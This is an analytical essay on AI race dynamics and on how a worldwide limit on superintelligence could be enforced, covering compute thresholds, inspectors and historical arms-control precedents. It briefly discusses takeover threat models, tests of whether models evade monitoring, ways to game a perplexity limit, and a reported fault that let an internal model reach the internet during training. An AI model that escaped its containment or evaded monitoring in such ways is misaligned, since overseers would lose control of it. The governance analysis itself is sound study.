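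A careful leader in this model can slow down without letting a careless rival win, because it can speed up again if the rival does not hold back. That only works if it can see what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that it is harder for firms to hold back together when each can temporarily hide its latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model could not use it to respond to each other.

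Neither model includes the mistakes that people make under pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely people played. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short game in which risks fell only on the player who took them. If groups that fall behind in a real race also become reckless, a careful group that pulls ahead may make its rivals more dangerous, and it would then have less time to stop them from finishing.

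### Whether the reply feeds the race

If the first superintelligence decides the future, everyone has a reason to build it first, including people who had not thought of racing until they heard this argument. Critics have therefore argued that the first-mover reply helps create the danger it is meant to remove.

In "Total Tech Wars", a 2008 post in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that people can describe any new technology as a war, because some will gain more from it than others. He wrote that a total war exists exactly when a substantial group believes it does, since the other side then has to fight back. He asked people not to create one "by sloppy discussion of it as a possibility", and noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

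Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology, and described three cases. Progress may be so smooth that nobody can dominate even if the competitors share nothing. It may be steeper, so that one competitor pulls ahead only if they don't share their discoveries. Or it may contain cliffs, where one discovery lets somebody take over the world even if the competitors share everything. Beliefs about a race can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He put AI in the third, where somebody could take over the world whether or not people talked about the possibility.

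Even if he was right about the cliffs, people's beliefs could still affect when they join the race and how many join. He had also tried to reduce the conflict by proposing that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want. Careful projects could cooperate on that more easily than if one meant to impose libertarianism and another social democracy. This would reduce hostility among idealists, but it offers less to a government that wants to stay in power.

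Shulman and Armstrong compared the race for nuclear weapons with a race to create an intelligence explosion. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Those gaps did not let the United States disarm the others without unacceptable consequences. But if AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of a few months might let a country safely disarm even nuclear powers. States that distrusted their rivals would then have strong reasons to push their research forward and keep it under government control.

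A careful company might win the race and then be taken over by its government. In the 2008 debate, Shulman considered a company with an unassailable lead in running copies of human minds on computers. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would very likely nationalize it.

Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" afterwards. But the same advantage would make losing to a careless or hostile power much worse, which in the 2013 model means higher enmity and therefore higher risk.

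Believing that one is the careful group makes this worse. Tan modelled two competitors that are ready to deploy an AI, each expecting the other to go ahead if it waits. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster does 1,000 of damage to each competitor, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Going first is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −460 on average, which is 40 better than the −500 from letting the rival go first. If a disaster did ten times as much damage, the difference would still be 40, because both competitors suffer the damage whoever causes it.

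Now suppose that one competitor thinks its own machine has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first is then better by 150, and would be better by 1,050 if a disaster did ten times as much damage. The more this competitor fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both sides can have it at once, since each can believe its own machine is safer.

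Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy no matter what. If both sides could avoid any damage by waiting, the size of a possible disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges that other researchers found stable cooperation when they modelled the choice before a race began. Sharing the prize would also reduce the incentive to go first. If the loser received a quarter of it, the prize would have to be twice as valuable to make going first worthwhile.

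The founders of today's leading companies reasoned much like Tan's saviours. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important for a leading research institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affected society. It also worried that a race late in development would leave no time for precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

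Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic said that safety research needs access to the most advanced models, and therefore an institution that can work with large models while putting safety first.

These reasons make some sense, but each group that acts on them adds a competitor. In the 2013 model, with μ and enmity both at 1 and all capabilities public, a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%, even if it joined out of worry about the other two. OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival would have avoided this, but it applied only if OpenAI judged the rival careful enough.

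Racing also leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that developers who race have less time at each level of AI ability to study their systems and use them to help with safety research.

Whether a careful newcomer helps depends on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose each existing developer's machine has an 80% chance of being safe, and a newcomer whose machine is 90% likely to be safe has a 25% chance of winning. If nobody hurries, the newcomer's entry raises the chance of a safe winner from 80% to 82.5%. If its entry makes everyone rush, and this makes each machine three percentage points less likely to be safe, the chance of a safe winner is 79.5%, slightly lower than if the newcomer had stayed out.

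## Could every developer be stopped?

If some authority could stop every developer, nobody would need a careful group to win the race. According to the inevitability argument, no authority can. People began to dispute this in 2000, and they disagreed less about the danger than about how much a ban would have to cover.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the size of a ban

In an essay for Wired (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves, and he thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He considered two alternatives and rejected both. People could move into space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow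 those who left. They could also build shields against the new technologies, but he thought these would be at least as dangerous.

His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. These weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if it never did the work. A country that leads in AI could reason the same way, because its discoveries help everyone behind it.

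Joy thought verification would be possible, but harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from legitimate work. In 1945, military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and bomb tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. The new technologies had widespread commercial uses, so inspectors would have to look inside companies that wanted to protect their secrets.

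Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that nanotechnology was the result of countless separate projects, in every industry, to make parts smaller. He wrote that a ban on the whole field would prevent cures for diseases and be "economic suicide" for whoever obeyed it. It would also drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop such technologies, and that even this would probably fail.

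These arguments are against broad bans, but Kurzweil supported narrow ones, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators to oversee the technology and police to use computers for surveillance, so his plan needed some of the monitoring that makes a ban unattractive. The economic argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that gives up a technology falls behind only if its competitors keep it.

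A ban on superintelligence could be narrow in Kurzweil's sense, since it would leave today's medical and office systems alone. But a narrow ban would have trouble meeting Joy's rule about verification, because a company training a better office assistant uses the same chips, and much the same methods, as one trying to build a superintelligence. Broadening the ban to cover both companies would make it easier to check but harder to accept.

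According to Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle thought a ban had to be perfect, because relinquishment that is 99.99% effective leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 groups could build a superintelligence and each has a 1% chance of producing an unconstrained one. Without a ban, at least one failure is almost certain. If a ban stops 99% of the groups, ten remain, and the total risk falls to about 10%. Merkle's worry is that those ten will be the least careful. If each has a 10% risk, the total is about 65%, still a large improvement. If working in secret also keeps nine of the ten from finishing, the total falls back to 10%. An imperfect ban is therefore still useful, unless the groups that ignore it can do alone what the others could do together.

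The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), objected that people had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and that coercive enforcement would create a dystopia. The futurist Jamais Cascio also objected to prohibition, arguing that attempts to prevent a technological singularity would drive the work into secretive agencies and large corporations. But in IEET's *Open the Future* he denied that technological development is "a law of the universe" and argued that people could choose their future.

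### Hibbard's wealthy organizations

Whether developers could work in secret depends on the resources they need. Joy and Kurzweil worried about college laboratories, but Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers that cost $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He thought individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organizations would hire them, buy their work or read it in public journals, and then build their own values into the machines.

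Hibbard wanted a public movement to win regulation that included an agency to monitor AI development. He compared this regulation to the rules on dangerous cars and pollution. Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and had relied on the best researchers to be the most careful. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions was dangerous.

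He was right about the cost. A single large data centre now costs several times his figure of $5 billion. This helps a regulator, who can find wealthy organizations, seize their money and threaten their executives with prison. But these organizations can also spend a great deal on political opposition to regulation.

When George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, the American government threatened him with prison if he publicized his work. Hibbard (2005) cited this case in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* and expected officials to take over a small group's AI in the same way. But ideas that fit in a journal article are much harder to contain than a machine that fills a building, and Hibbard added that the government had since more or less given up on suppressing such research because so many people had published on cryptography.

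Hibbard thought that anyone who campaigned to stop others from building AI would probably lose, because voters would benefit so much from increasingly intelligent systems. His prediction is less certain than it looked in 2005, because in 2026 polls many more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. But people who dislike the pace may still vote to keep AI products.

### What enforcement needs

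To enforce a limit on AI, an authority needs something it can observe, and computing power is the best candidate. Most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips go into data centres that satellites can photograph and that draw as much electricity as a town, which power companies can measure. De Garis expected the police to search homes for Cosmists, and Kurzweil expected them to face countless nanotechnology projects, but with today's AI methods, inspectors could start with a limited number of very large buildings.

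The authority then needs a threshold, which is hard to set. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, and California's AI safety law of 2025 both applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, some of them far fewer. A limit at 10²⁶ would have missed most of that year's models from one of the two leading companies.

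To see what a lower threshold would involve, suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, developers use 40% of that capacity, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling.

| Calculations in training | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 400 kilowatts |
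| 10²³ | 29 | 40 kilowatts |

The first row describes an industrial site, and the last describes a few racks in an office basement. Thousands of universities and companies own that much equipment for ordinary reasons.

Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing and visit often enough. One surprise visit a year has only a 27% chance of falling within a 100-day training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed evaluators who work permanently inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that these evaluators would monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power, which would help them tell whether a company that promised to slow down had done so.

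Without such access, outsiders have to take a company's word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date of the training run it delayed by six weeks, or would see the new one. Access creates the trade-secret problem Joy described. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment, and whether the removal mattered to its findings. A Chinese government that wanted proof of American restraint would probably not accept such removals, and an American company would be very unlikely to show China more than Anthropic showed METR.

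A violation must then have consequences before the violator finishes building a superintelligence. Within one country, a court can order a company to stop and the power company can cut off its electricity. Between countries, the options are sanctions, withholding chips, sabotage and war. Most laws work by punishing people afterwards, which would do nothing about a superintelligence that was already out of control.

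Finally, an authority that wants to keep preventing the same system must lower its threshold as fast as people learn to build that system with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a system that needs 29,000 chips today will need 29 in a little over six years, even if the chips do not improve.

### Three precedents

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed quickly. Joy recounts how the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others proposed that nations hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

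Later efforts did better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Most countries instead joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and relies on international inspectors. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and only nine countries have them today. The total number of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. So states can restrain a weapon they badly want, which counts against the claim that restraint is futile. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a good result, since none has used them in war since 1945, but the same limit on unconstrained superintelligences would be a terrible failure if one is enough for disaster.

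Joy's favourite example, biological weapons, turned out worse. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

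The convention had no inspectors, so this is evidence about a ban without verification. Biological work is also easier to hide than a data centre, since a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. More worryingly, Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, the most admired example of a country giving up a weapon alone, did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

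Editing the genes of human embryos so that their descendants inherit the changes is a closer match for a commercial technology. Dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced twin girls with edited genes. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, although the tools are cheap and many laboratories have them. Scientific norms and the threat of prison can evidently hold back a practice that thousands of people could attempt.

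He still did it, and the authorities acted only after the children existed. There was also little to gain by being first, since no country expected edited babies to give it an advantage over its rivals within a few years. By 2025 new companies had begun to raise money for research on the technique, so the restraint may be temporary.

None of these cases combines all three features that make AI difficult: immense profitability, usefulness to armies and danger after a single failure. Each rule reduced the number of people who did what it banned, but none stopped everyone.

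### From winning the race to banning it

In 2008 Yudkowsky preferred to bet on a single careful project, but he has since changed his mind about which strategy is realistic. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

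His reason was that AI was improving much faster than anyone's ability to align it. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in early 2024 that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and shifted its efforts to persuading governments and the public. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, suggested that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. Under the assumptions in the table above, eight of these chips could do about 3 × 10²² calculations in 100 days, or about 1/3,000 of the threshold in California's law.

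Yudkowsky now agrees with the inevitability argument that any careless builder could end the world, and that a careful one probably could not prevent this by winning the race. But he rejects the argument's most political premise, because he still thinks governments could stop every developer if they chose to. His change of strategy does not show that a ban would work, since he argues only that nothing else will.

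The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked for less in October 2025. Its one-sentence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, and tens of thousands of people soon followed. A petition cannot stop anybody, but this one is evidence against the idea that nobody wants a ban. Its conditions also let people support it without giving up superintelligence permanently.

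One proposal needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world with AI. A state could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, attack the data centres. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

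According to the inevitability argument, a state will build superintelligence because it fears what a rival could do with it. The proposal relies on the same fear, which also gives the state a reason to sabotage the rival's project. Sabotage can work without a world government or much trust, so the proposal counts against the claim that only a central authority could stop everyone. But a state has to notice the rival's project in time, judge correctly how close it is to superintelligence, and risk a war over that judgment. If the decisive advance came from better programs on ordinary hardware, or within a few weeks, there might be nothing to notice until it was too late. Each state would also have a reason to bury its data centres to protect them from sabotage.

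### The companies' proposals in 2026

The leading companies have themselves asked for limits. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested in May 2023 an annual cap on the growth of the most powerful AI and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. The companies had adopted no such cap by the autumn of 2026, which counts in favour of the pessimists.

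OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its reinforcement learning in August, then paused again for 11 days in September. According to Infobae, the September pause began when a fault in OpenAI's network filters let an internal model connect to the internet during training. The pause shows that a company can stop quickly when it finds a specific fault. It provides little evidence about whether anyone could force a company to stop, because OpenAI decided when to pause and when to start again.

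Stopping together is legally risky. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and his rivals agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had conspired to hold back improvements to their products. Laws against cartels exist to make companies compete, so here they help keep the race going. A legislature could remove this obstacle by granting an exemption.

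In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that all frontier companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each one. OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal was a way to control the pace. It limits something observable but lacks most of what enforcement needs. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for violations.

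The quantity is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. IT之家 gives his comparison of OpenAI's older models by training loss (a form of perplexity, where lower is better) and by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index (where higher is better).

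| Model | Training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. It would also have given developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers a more likely source of misbehaviour. He preferred to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident auditors.

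Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) noted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with a limit on perplexity. They still thought such a limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow down.

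This exchange is modest evidence against the claim that nobody can stop. Two fierce competitors published data they had kept secret and argued in public about how to measure a limit, which is how arms control usually starts. But neither has accepted a limit that the other could enforce.

Amodei had meanwhile proposed a law that, according to Tech Trenches, would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait that exempts safety work.

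A fixed wait after each model matters more as AI research gets faster. In Sotala's fast takeoff, each model takes half as long to design as the last, starting from 24 months. If developers must also wait three months after every model, the intervals become 27, 15, 9 and 6 months and never fall below three. Research speed then doubles at most every three months and never becomes infinite. With a two-week wait, it could double every two weeks. In practice the wait would slow research less than this, because a company could continue its research with the previous model. The rule also wouldn't prevent a developer from building a single model that was already too dangerous to build.

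### Washington and Beijing

No company can bind a foreign government, and Amodei accepted that this limits how much democracies can slow down. He wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average, so by his reasoning democracies can't gain even one extra year unless their lead grows or China also slows down.

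A larger lead might not persuade the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it felt safe doing so, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models consistently test behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian thinks this is because they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If no lead ever feels large enough, a promise to slow down after getting ahead is worth very little. This is good evidence for the inevitability argument because it suggests fear could keep a race going even when one side is clearly winning.

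American export controls are the closest thing to a working system of enforcement. Since November 2026 they have also covered data centres outside China, so owning the building no longer determines who may use the chips. This shows that a government can identify the key input, follow it abroad and deny it to somebody. American prosecutors have shown in several cases that smugglers got chips through, but a project that needs tens of thousands of chips is harder to supply by smuggling.

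But the controls are meant to win the race. They slow one competitor but not the others, and they give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would remove the best means of enforcing a later agreement. The controls therefore support the view that a ban is feasible, but they also give reason to doubt that one will happen.

Amodei wants both the controls and cooperation with China, two goals that are in tension. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a newspaper that the Communist Party controls, called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That criticism doesn't show that the Chinese government would refuse to negotiate. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, although it was meant to spread the technology's benefits as well as to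 manage its risks.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a few small things. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, as Amodei noted with approval, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure restricts what anyone may build, but a hotline would help each side learn about the other's accidents, and shared fear of an accident could make both prefer to stop.

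### Delay and permanent prevention

Nearly all the plans that companies and governments discussed in 2026 would delay superintelligence. In 2023, Amodei thought delay made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn how to align dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models are good enough to learn from, so extra time would be useful.

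Whether a year or two is enough depends on how hard the problem is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Amodei has to believe competent operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If they can, a year or two could prevent the disaster for good, because safe systems would arrive before unsafe ones and safe methods would be easy to copy. If Yudkowsky is right, the delay would mostly postpone the disaster.

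If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody successfully breaks a ban, the ban has an 82% chance of lasting 10 years, a 36% chance of lasting 50 and a 13% chance of lasting a century. At 5% per year, the chance of lasting 50 years is 8%. The inevitability argument is most plausible over such long periods, since any constant yearly risk eventually leads to failure. But the ban would still last 50 years on average at 2% and 20 years at 5%, which is far more time than any careful company could gain by being ahead.

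The yearly risk would probably change over time. Inspectors learn from experience, and each violation they catch makes the next attempt harder to hide. But the forbidden system would need fewer chips every year, so the ban would have to extend from data centres to offices and finally to ordinary computers. Enforcing it there would require something like the police state that de Garis described. Governments could postpone this by also restricting better chips and research on more efficient training, but the narrow ban would then become the broad kind that Kurzweil thought nobody would accept.
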